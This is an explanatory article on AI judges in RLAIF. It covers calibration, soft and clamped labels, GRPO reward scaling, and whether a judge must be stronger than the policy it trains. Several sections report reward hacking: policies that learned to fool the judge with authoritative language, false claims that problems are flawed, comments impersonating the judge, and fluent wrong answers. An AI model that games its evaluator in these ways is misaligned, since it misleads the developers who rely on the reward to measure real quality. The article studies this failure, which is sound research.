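Suppose two judges each estimate the probability that an answer is good, and half of the answers are good. The first judge gives 0.95 to every good answer and 0.85 to every bad one. It ranks the answers perfectly, but its probabilities can't be taken at face value, since every answer it gives 0.85 is bad. The second judge gives 0.55 to half of the answers, of which 55% are good, and 0.45 to the rest, of which 45% are good. It is perfectly calibrated but barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

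| Judge | Accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 50% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.363 |
| Cautious | 55% | 0.55 | 0 | 0.248 |

Researchers compute the calibration error by sorting the probabilities into bands and finding the gap in each band between the average probability and the actual share of good answers. They then average the gaps, usually giving more weight to bands that contain more probabilities. The Brier score, where lower is better, also reflects how informative the probabilities are.

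The generous judge is easy to fix. A developer could learn from a few labeled answers that 0.95 means good and 0.85 means bad, and replacing those scores with 1 and 0 would make the judge perfect. Replacing the cautious judge's scores would not help, because it can hardly tell good answers from bad ones. A low calibration error is therefore not enough to recommend a judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that a judge that always gives the overall share of good answers as its score has a calibration error of zero.

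### Why constitutional AI relied on calibration

Bai and colleagues expected their probability labels to be fairly well calibrated because of earlier work at Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested pretrained models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and solved examples improved calibration further.

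Accuracy also rose with size, but across the tasks in BIG-Bench the researchers found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When the models had to say whether a given answer was true or false, the largest one was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident and where labels affect a preference model most.

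Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter judge's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. They also judged that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, and suspected that calibration was the reason, but they gave no figures for the difference.

The preference model's loss function suggests why soft labels could help. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the two answers' scores equals the label minus the preference model's current probability. If that probability is 0.5, a hard label of 1 gives a gradient of 0.5, even when the judge was only guessing. A soft label of 0.9 gives 0.4, and a soft label of 0.5 gives 0, so that comparison doesn't change the model.

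Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the pairs in one half of the data and guesses on the other half. With hard labels, the average signal (the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones) is 0.4, so training needs about 6.3 times as many labels as it would with a perfect judge. With calibrated soft labels, the guesses don't push training toward either answer. The signal from the other half is 0.8, so training needs about 1.6 times as many labels from that half as it would from a perfect judge, or 3.1 times as many counting the guesses. Calibration therefore halves the number of labels needed, assuming that all the pairs concern the same distinction.

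### What clamping discards

The judge's probabilities became poorly calibrated when Bai and colleagues asked it to reason before choosing. They used the model trained for helpfulness as this judge because it wrote better reasoning than the pretrained model. The reasoning usually named the preferred option, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on them learned to give more extreme responses.

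The researchers responded by clamping the labels, first raising any below 0.20 to 0.20 and lowering any above 0.80 to 0.80, which slightly improved the results. Limits of 0.40 and 0.60 worked better still, and they used these in their main experiments. The table shows how the narrower limits affect a label when the preference model starts with a probability of 0.5. The final gap is the difference between the two scores at which training on the label no longer changes them.

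| Judge's probability for A | Clamped label | Pull before and after clamping | Final gap before and after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.10 | 4.6 → 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.10 | 2.2 → 0.41 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.41 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.20 |

A clamped label of 0.60 could have started as 0.65 or 0.99. Nearly all the labels were close to 0 or 1 after reasoning, so clamping moved nearly all of them to one of the two limits and preserved only which response the judge preferred. In effect, the researchers were using hard labels with much less influence on training.

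Clamping doesn't necessarily improve calibration. If the judge is right on 85% of pairs, a label of 0.99 overstates its reliability by 0.14, while a label of 0.60 understates it by 0.25. The clamped labels would have the larger calibration error, yet they trained a better policy. One likely reason is that a confident wrong label makes the preference model learn a large score gap in the wrong direction. Another possibility is that smaller gaps weakened the harmlessness reward relative to the helpfulness reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

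The policy trained with reasoning and clamped labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels without reasoning. A judge's verdicts can therefore train a policy about as well with almost all information about the judge's confidence removed.

Adjusting the temperature is a gentler fix that, unlike clamping, keeps the order of the judge's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF seemed badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This divides the log-odds between two options by 2.5, so a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and 0.90 becomes 0.71. It might not have helped Bai and colleagues much, because a judge that has already named its choice may give about 0.99 to both strong and weak preferences.

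### Scoring one answer at a time

In direct scoring, Lee and colleagues based the reward on the judge's expected score for a single answer. For summaries, they told the judge that 1 meant awful and 10 meant perfect.

Suppose the judge's probabilities for one summary are 0.5 for a score of 7, 0.4 for 8 and 0.1 for 9. For another summary, they are 0.3 for 6, 0.6 for 7 and 0.1 for 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, so a trainer who used only that score would give both summaries the same reward. The expected scores are 7.6 and 6.8, which become rewards of 0.47 and 0.29 on the scale from −1 to 1.

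Human raters preferred the policy trained this way to the starting policy in 74% of comparisons for summaries (65% after correcting for length) and 66% for helpful dialogue. The judge was the smallest PaLM 2 model, which had often chosen between summaries based on their position. Scoring one summary at a time removes that error, which may partly explain why such a weak judge was useful.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested how much information the expected score adds. Their judges used a scale of 1 to 9 to score pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of judges. A judge was right about a pair if it gave the better answer the higher score, and a tie counted as half right.

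| Judge | Reasoning, most likely score | Reasoning, expected score | No reasoning, most likely score | No reasoning, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |

When the judges scored answers without reasoning, using the expected score instead of the most likely score raised accuracy by 4 points for GPT-4o and by 7 to 9 points for the smaller judges. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores were tied on 35% of pairs, and in 69% of those its expected score was higher for the better answer.

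Reasoning reduced the benefit because it narrowed the spread of the judge's probabilities, much as it did for Bai and colleagues. Reasoning can still help small judges, though. When Prometheus-2-7B had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them, its accuracy on another test, MT-Bench, was 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without.

### Which errors of scale affect training

Whether a judge's miscalibration affects the policy depends on what the training algorithm does with the scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so a judge that scores every answer in the group two points too high does no harm. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes any uniform stretching or shrinking of the scores, but some versions of GRPO omit this step.

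| Error in the judge's scores | Picking the higher score (online DPO) | GRPO with division | GRPO without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers to a prompt score too high by the same amount | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| All differences are too small by the same factor | No effect | No effect | Smaller updates |
| The order is right, but probabilities are too close to 0 and 1 | No effect | Wrong relative weights | Wrong relative weights and usually larger updates |
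| A bad answer scores above a good one | Wrong label | Wrong direction | Wrong direction |

For example, suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of being good. With these as rewards, standard GRPO gives the second answer an advantage of 0.34. If an overconfident judge triples the log-odds, the probabilities become about 0.999, 0.77, 0.23 and 0.001. The second answer's advantage doubles to 0.68, although the answers' ranking hasn't changed. Training then reinforces a doubtful answer more strongly than it should.

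Division also amplifies meaningless differences. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes this problem in using GRPO to train a 26-billion-parameter judge, with rewards for both correct verdicts and calibration. In 78% of groups, the judge picked the same side in every sampled verdict, so small differences in calibration supplied much of the remaining signal. The developers therefore left out the division.

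### How overconfident current judges are

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to choose between correct and subtly incorrect answers from JudgeBench and to state their confidence. The table shows five of them. The last column adds each model's calibration error to its accuracy, which gives its average confidence if it was overconfident throughout.

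| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 0.327 | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 0.570 | 84% |

Among the three GPT-4.1 models, the smaller ones have larger calibration errors. But the calculated confidence hardly varies between the models, so the smaller ones look worse calibrated mainly because they were less accurate. Some accuracies are well below 50% even though there were only two possible answers. The scoring may have counted something else as wrong, such as unreadable or inconsistent verdicts, which would also inflate the calibration error.

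RLAIF usually takes its soft labels from the probabilities of the answer tokens rather than from the judge's stated confidence, and these probabilities can be even less reliable. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two on 490 pairs. The average error across confidence bands was 0.12 when the judge wrote out a probability and 0.27 when the researchers read it from the tokens. Where the token probability for answer A averaged 0.98, A won 61% of the time, so a label clamped at 0.60 would have been almost exactly right for those pairs.

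*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of obtaining better probabilities. One is to sample ten verdicts and use the share that agree with the majority. Another is a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict is right. The researchers fitted the probes to verdicts they could check, using the Brier score as the loss. The table shows calibration errors on pairs where one answer is objectively correct and on RewardBench, which the researchers did not use to fit the probes.

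| Test and method | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, stated confidence | 0.174 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Correctness, ten verdicts | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.202 |
| Correctness, probe | 0.075 | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| RewardBench, stated confidence | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| RewardBench, ten verdicts | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| RewardBench, probe | 0.145 | 0.106 | 0.067 |

Size alone doesn't predict these results. On the correctness pairs, the larger Llama model's stated confidence was better calibrated than the smaller one's, but agreement among its ten verdicts was a less reliable sign that it was right, plausibly because it repeated the same mistakes more consistently. With a probe, the 8-billion-parameter judge was better calibrated than the 70-billion-parameter judge was without one. The Qwen judge scored both answers while the Llama judges only named a winner, so its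 figures aren't fully comparable with theirs.

The probes did worse on RewardBench because they were too cautious. The judges were usually right on that test, so their high stated confidence happened to match their accuracy. A developer can't tell from an easy test whether a judge's confidence falls when comparisons get harder.

*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training the judge to match the whole distribution of human opinion instead of the majority label. If three out of five annotators prefer answer A, the judge's target is then 0.6 rather than 1. This 0.6 means that people disagree, while a probe's 0.6 on a mathematics problem means that the judge may have made a mistake, but a weaker label makes sense in both cases.

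### Whether training needs calibrated scores

Calibration is useful but not essential for most of the training methods described so far. Online DPO uses only which answer the judge prefers, as do clamped labels in practice, and GRPO removes the simplest errors of scale. Calibration matters more when the trainer accepts every answer above a fixed score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the generous judge in the first example would accept every answer, so its J would be zero even though it ranks perfectly. The trainer could fix this by raising the cut-off to 0.9.

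Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Each estimated the probability that a solution to a math problem was correct. One used ordinary token probabilities, and the other had an extra component trained to give probabilities over a set of options. They shifted and scaled the log-odds from both judges, fitting the adjustment to 1,024 labeled answers from other models. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps with each judge, using GRPO without division, and tested it on 500 separate problems.

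| Reward | Calibration error during training | AUC during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Judge using token probabilities | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Judge with the extra component | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The judge with the extra component had half the calibration error of the other judge, and the policy trained with it scored 1.3 points higher, though the difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1). That judge also ranked answers slightly better, so even a real gain might not come from calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the small difference to the 57% of groups in which the policy's answers were all right or all wrong, which left little for the policy to learn from either judge. They work for the company that built the better calibrated judge,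 and they trained only one policy with each reward.

Calibration may matter more on harder problems. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a policy only on problems the starting model mostly failed. The judge with the extra component gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.89. The policy solved 74.1% of the test problems, against 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, a difference that could again be due to chance. The researchers blame the judge's overconfidence and suggest adjusting the judge again with about a hundred labeled hard answers.

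An adjustment that works on one kind of task can fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this problem on fixed sets of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor's adjustment, fitted to mathematics, reduced the calibration error of the judge with the extra component in four other domains, but increased the error of the judge using token probabilities in all four. On instruction-following tasks, the latter's error rose from 0.199 to 0.300. A developer therefore needs some labels from each domain and may need new ones as the policy changes.

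Calibration also doesn't protect against systematic errors. A judge that is right on 90% of easy pairs and 40% of hard ones is right on 65% overall if the two kinds are equally common. If it always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.65, its calibration error is zero, but its labels still favour the worse answer on 60% of the hard pairs.

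## Whether the judge must be stronger than the model it trains

A judge's accuracy and calibration depend on the answers it judges, and in training those answers come from the policy. A judge that works well with a weak policy may therefore fail with a strong one. Developers face this problem when they use an older or cheaper model or a copy of the policy as the judge, and when the policy becomes more capable than its judge during training.

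### The gap account and the judge account

Researchers have proposed two accounts of what decides whether such training works.

According to the *gap account*, whether a judge is good enough depends on how much more capable it is than the policy, so no judge is good enough for every policy. The reasoning is that a policy gains undeserved reward by writing wrong answers in which the judge finds no fault. A more capable policy writes wrong answers whose faults are harder to find, and a more capable judge finds more of them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy.

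According to the *judge account*, every judge accepts some wrong answers before training begins. Even a policy less capable than the judge will sometimes write one of these answers, and reinforcement learning then makes them more common. The speed and extent of hacking depend on how many wrong answers the judge accepts, so a developer could set a minimum standard for the judge without knowing much about the policy.

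The accounts make different predictions in two situations. If the policy gets stronger while the judge stays the same, the gap account predicts earlier hacking, while the judge account predicts little change. If both get stronger in step, the gap account predicts no change, while the judge account predicts later and milder hacking. Many experiments change only the judge, and their results fit both accounts because a better judge is also further ahead of the policy.

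### Judges no larger than the policy

The early evidence addressed only whether a judge no larger than the policy could improve it at all. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on labels from the largest. They then repeated the summarization experiment with the smallest model as the judge.

| Judge | Agreement with human preferences | Policy preferred to its starting point |
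|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, larger than the policy | 78.0% | 71% |
| PaLM 2 XS, same size as the policy | 62.7% | 68% |

Agreement fell by 15 points, but the win rate fell by only 3, and that 3-point drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Averaging the labels over both orders of the summaries may partly explain why the win rate fell less. If the judge chose a summary only by its position, the averaged label would be near one half, which gives the preference model little to learn from but doesn't push it toward the wrong summary.

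The judge and the policy were the same size, but the policy had been fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts and the judge on general instructions. In Lee and colleagues' direct-scoring experiment on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same checkpoint (saved copy of a model) as the starting policy, and the trained policy still had a win rate of 66%. A judge therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the policy to be useful. These win rates don't correct for response length, though, and the experiments don't show how long the improvement would have lasted.

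In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), Tao and Li studied far smaller judges and report that preference labels from a model with only 125 million parameters can match or exceed human labels as training data. This result suggests that a very small model can produce useful preference labels. It doesn't show that such a small model could read and apply a constitution, which is a different ability from telling better answers from worse ones in a familiar kind of data.

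### A policy that judges itself

Lee and colleagues kept the judge frozen while the policy changed, but in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both policy and judge. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and was then prompted to score them. DPO trained it on pairs built from those scores, and the updated model wrote and judged the answers in the next round. After three rounds it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model compares the answers, and it had also become better at judging.

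The judge doesn't need to start out stronger than the model it trains if judging improves along with answering, because each round then supplies a better judge for the next. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that self-rewarding training relies on this expectation. However, the preference pairs directly train the model only to write better answers, so any improvement in its judging is a side effect.

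A later method, Meta-Rewarding, addresses this weakness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that if the judge stagnates while the policy improves, feedback quality levels off and the policy starts to hack the reward. Meta-Rewarding therefore gives the model a third role, as a meta-judge that grades its own verdicts, and trains it on those grades too. But the meta-judge is still the same model, so an error it makes in all three roles can survive.

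A policy can also improve under its own judgment without gaining any new information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of the method in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current policy gives it, with no prompted verdict. Training then fits the new policy so that, for any two answers y and y′,

log [π_new(y)/π_old(y)] − log [π_new(y′)/π_old(y′)] = log π_old(y) − log π_old(y′)

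Rearranging this gives π_new(y)/π_new(y′) = [π_old(y)/π_old(y′)]². If the fit is exact, each round squares the odds between the two answers.

Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.6 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Each round squares the odds, which raises the probability of the right answer to 0.69 after one round and 0.84 after two. If the right answer had started at 0.4, two rounds would have lowered it to 0.16. This is called sharpening, because it concentrates the policy on the answers that were already most likely. It raises average accuracy if those answers are mostly right, but it can't correct the ones that are wrong.

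A prompted self-judge can do more than this if the model recognises some of the errors it still makes. Researchers still use self-judges as baselines. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), for example, includes one in which a frozen copy of the starting policy, Qwen3.5-9B, judges each answer correct or incorrect.

### When a stronger judge is also a better author

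Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a judge stronger than the model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. Open models at the time were often trained in two stages. A "teacher" model wrote answers for supervised fine-tuning, then the judge, which they call the "critic", compared answers for the second stage. In popular datasets the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the critic was the stronger GPT-4.

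The researchers trained several families of open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on the same set of prompts. In the two-step version, they used 10% of the prompts for fine-tuning and the rest for DPO on the critic's choices. They measured the results by having the critic compare each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, which wrote the answers for fine-tuning, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude as the critic raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most models. But fine-tuning on the critic's own answers, without any feedback, did as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains came "virtually entirely" from using a teacher weaker than the critic. The finding is more striking because the critic also measured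 the results, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

One proposed explanation comes from a simulated choice among 100 actions. The teacher's choices ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that copied 500,000 of the teacher's choices did better than one that learned from 500,000 perfectly judged pairs of its own choices. A judge can only favour the better of the choices it is shown, and the student rarely produced one as good as the teacher's.

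A good judge wasn't enough either. Feedback from GPT-4 barely helped Llama 7B, so the researchers swapped Llama's training pairs with Mistral 7B's.

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Each model scored about the same on both sets of pairs, so the models differed mainly in how well they could learn from the feedback, not in the answers that the critic had judged.

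These experiments don't test whether a judge must be stronger than the policy, because GPT-4 and Claude were well ahead of every model being trained. They do show that a developer with access to a stronger model should also consider training the policy on its answers. A judge no better than the policy has no better answers to copy, so it can only provide verdicts. Lee and colleagues' judge was the same size as the policy and still improved it, so the gains in their experiment can't have come from a critic stronger than the other models involved. Sharma and colleagues accept that AI feedback could work well if the pairs include enough good answers and the labels are accurate.

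### Varying the size of the policy

An experiment can separate the gap account from the judge account only if it changes the policy as well as the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with preference models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had a 6-billion-parameter preference model, the reference evaluator, label pairs of answers. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and then trained policies against these smaller models.

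As training went on, true quality rose and then fell. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions). They found that true quality followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the errors of the preference model undo it. The value of α was almost the same for preference models of every size, while β fell smoothly as they got larger.

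Setting the derivative of R to zero shows that quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises peak quality from 1.36 to 1.79. A modest improvement in the preference model therefore lets training continue much further before quality declines, but there is no particular preference model size at which the decline disappears.

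The researchers then held the preference model at 12 million parameters and trained two policies against it, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion, or 100 and 500 times its size. True quality peaked at almost the same distance for both policies, and the preference model overstated the true reward by almost the same amount. On the gap account, the larger policy should have exploited the preference model sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter preference model gave similar results.

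These findings support the judge account, but the evidence is narrow. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. They also expected that their models were too weak to manipulate a preference model deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold for policies that could. A preference model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons also differs from a prompted judge, because it has to learn the standard from data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size performed close to chance.

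### A judge that the policy overtakes

Kenton and colleagues tested a prompted judge that was weaker than the model it trained. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge read competition-style mathematics problems and the policy's solutions, without the correct answers. It decided eight times per solution whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

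The judge got 66.7% of the validation problems right when it answered them itself. The policy started slightly below that score and soon passed it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic arguing against each solution | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training with this judge alone raised the policy's accuracy to a peak about 6 points above the judge's own. After that, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the judge was capable enough to improve the policy but not to sustain the improvement as training continued.

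A judge can improve a policy more capable than itself because it only needs to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge works out each problem and accepts the policy's solution if their answers match. The judge solves two thirds of the problems, and when the policy is wrong, the judge makes the same mistake 5% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the policy's, it accepts 67% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The difference, J, is 0.62, even if the policy solves 75% of the problems.

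The same example shows how the benefit can run out. Suppose the judge always solves 200 of 300 problems and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 100. The policy starts by solving 60% of both kinds, or 180 in all. Training soon raises its score to 190 on the 200 problems the judge can solve. On the other 100, the judge rejects every correct answer. As long as it rejects all the answers in a group, their rewards are equal and training changes nothing, so the policy still solves 60 of these problems. Its accuracy is now 250 out of 300, or 83%, well above the judge's 67%. Eventually, though, the policy gives the judge's wrong answer to some of those 100 problems and gets a reward for it. Training reinforces the mistake, and accuracy falls back towards 67%.

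The policy in the real experiment also learned to persuade the judge in ways that had little to do with mathematics, such as using authoritative language, declaring some problems flawed, and adding comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Although the judge's weights never changed, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. These tricks work on any problem, whereas mathematical skill has to be learned for many different kinds of problem. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems so easily.

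The critic in the table is the policy itself in a second role. It reads the solution and argues that the answer is wrong, and its reward is the share of votes the solution loses. With these arguments, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The researchers had to limit the length of its arguments because it otherwise won almost every time by writing at length. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions didn't help. In a preliminary experiment, the policy hacked that setup faster than it hacked single verdicts.

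To test a still weaker judge, the researchers stopped the same model from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The policy hacked this judge faster, and the critic's arguments protected it less than they had protected the normal judge. When the policy also gave a rebuttal after the critic's argument, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with a critic. It was worse from the start, but its reliability declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

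In another test, the researchers told the policy to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak, because training overrode the instruction. With the weakened judge and no critic, the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction before it began to hack the judge. Even a poor judge can therefore correct glaring faults before the policy learns to exploit it.

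Both versions of the judge were the same model, so parameter count can't explain the weakened judge's results. But the results don't settle which of the two accounts is right. Every run started from the same policy, so preventing the judge from reasoning both made it less accurate and put it further behind the policy.

### Comparing judges with similar leads

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a single-author preprint by Haosen Wang from October 2026, was designed to distinguish between the accounts. Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 separate problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang tested 12 pairings of these policies with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge saw a problem and a solution but not the correct answer.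 The reward was the adjusted probability that the judge gave to "Yes" when asked, without reasoning first, whether the final answer was right.

Wang measured hacking as the rise in the judge's false positive rate divided by the largest rise possible. A score of 0 means the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 means it accepts all of them. The plateau is the average score over training steps 101 to 150.

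Wang measured the judge's lead over the policy as the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy that is right 33% of the time, the lead is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. Before most of the runs, Wang selected two comparisons in which the less accurate judge had the larger lead.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps until hacking reached 0.5 | Plateau |
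|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

If the capability gap between judge and policy determined how long the judge took to be fooled, the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as the other. In both comparisons it was fooled sooner and more completely. In comparison A, the weaker policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the stronger policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge.

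Across all 12 pairings, the plateau was lower for judges with a higher AUC at the start (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the plateau and the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and could be due to chance. The difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance, so it is not strong evidence for the judge account. This is partly because the lead is calculated by subtracting the same number for every judge paired with a given policy, so the lead and the AUC rank those judges identically. Only comparisons between the two policies can separate the effect of the lead from that of the AUC.

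AUC also leaves a good deal unexplained. The table shows three judges of similar size, each paired with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

The plateaus ranged from about a third of the scale to most of it, although the AUC values were similar. Within each family, the larger judge was more robust, but size didn't predict the result across families.

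### From an informative judge to an uninformative one

The weakest Qwen judge in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, quickly lost its value. Wang set the acceptance cut-offs so that each judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start. At its cut-off, the weakest judge also accepted 55.5% of the wrong answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Its J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was therefore 0.80 − 0.555 = 0.245, well above zero.

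Over steps 101 to 150, the judge accepted 98% of wrong answers. Its true positive rate for those steps isn't known, but it can't exceed 1, so J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) was at most 0.02. In the same run, the policy's accuracy rose from 61% to at most about 65% at step 40, then fell to 43% by step 150.

Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow but steady improvement if the judge's error rates stay fixed. But the rates changed, because the policy learned to write fluent wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge passed the informative threshold at the start, but training still left the policy worse than before. J only summarizes the judge's behavior here, because the reward was the judge's probability rather than an accept-or-reject verdict. A judge can accept nearly every answer and still give slightly more reward to the more convincing of two, whether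 or not it is correct.

None of the 12 pairings of judge and policy raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. With the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, both policies finished with the same accuracy they started with. With weaker judges, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to as low as 2%.

The policies might also have failed to improve because they had nothing more to learn, so Wang repeated the training with an answer key in place of the judge. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 problems, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so its earlier failure to improve was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its failure to improve under a judge isn't evidence that the judges were inadequate.

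A developer watching the training answers might have missed the problem, because with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of correct answers from the larger policy rose from 51% to 74%. In training, the policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities. When Wang had it pick the most likely token every time, accuracy after 50 steps had changed by only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the apparent progress was sharpening, in which the policy puts more probability on answers it already favored. Training with the answer key also caused sharpening early on, so sharpening isn't itself a sign of hacking.

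Kenton and colleagues' experiment probably turned out differently for several reasons. Their judge was a much larger model that reasoned at length and voted eight times, while Wang's judges gave one immediate verdict. Their policy also had more room to improve, since the answer key raised it from below 67% to 77%.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Wang also looked for a measurement that would predict hacking before training starts. Of eight candidates, the best on the first eight pairings was how steeply an answer's chance of being correct rose with the judge's score. Its correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction in advance and tested it on three new judges. It ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. Three judges are too few to choose between the measures, because a random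 guess would rank all three correctly one time in six.

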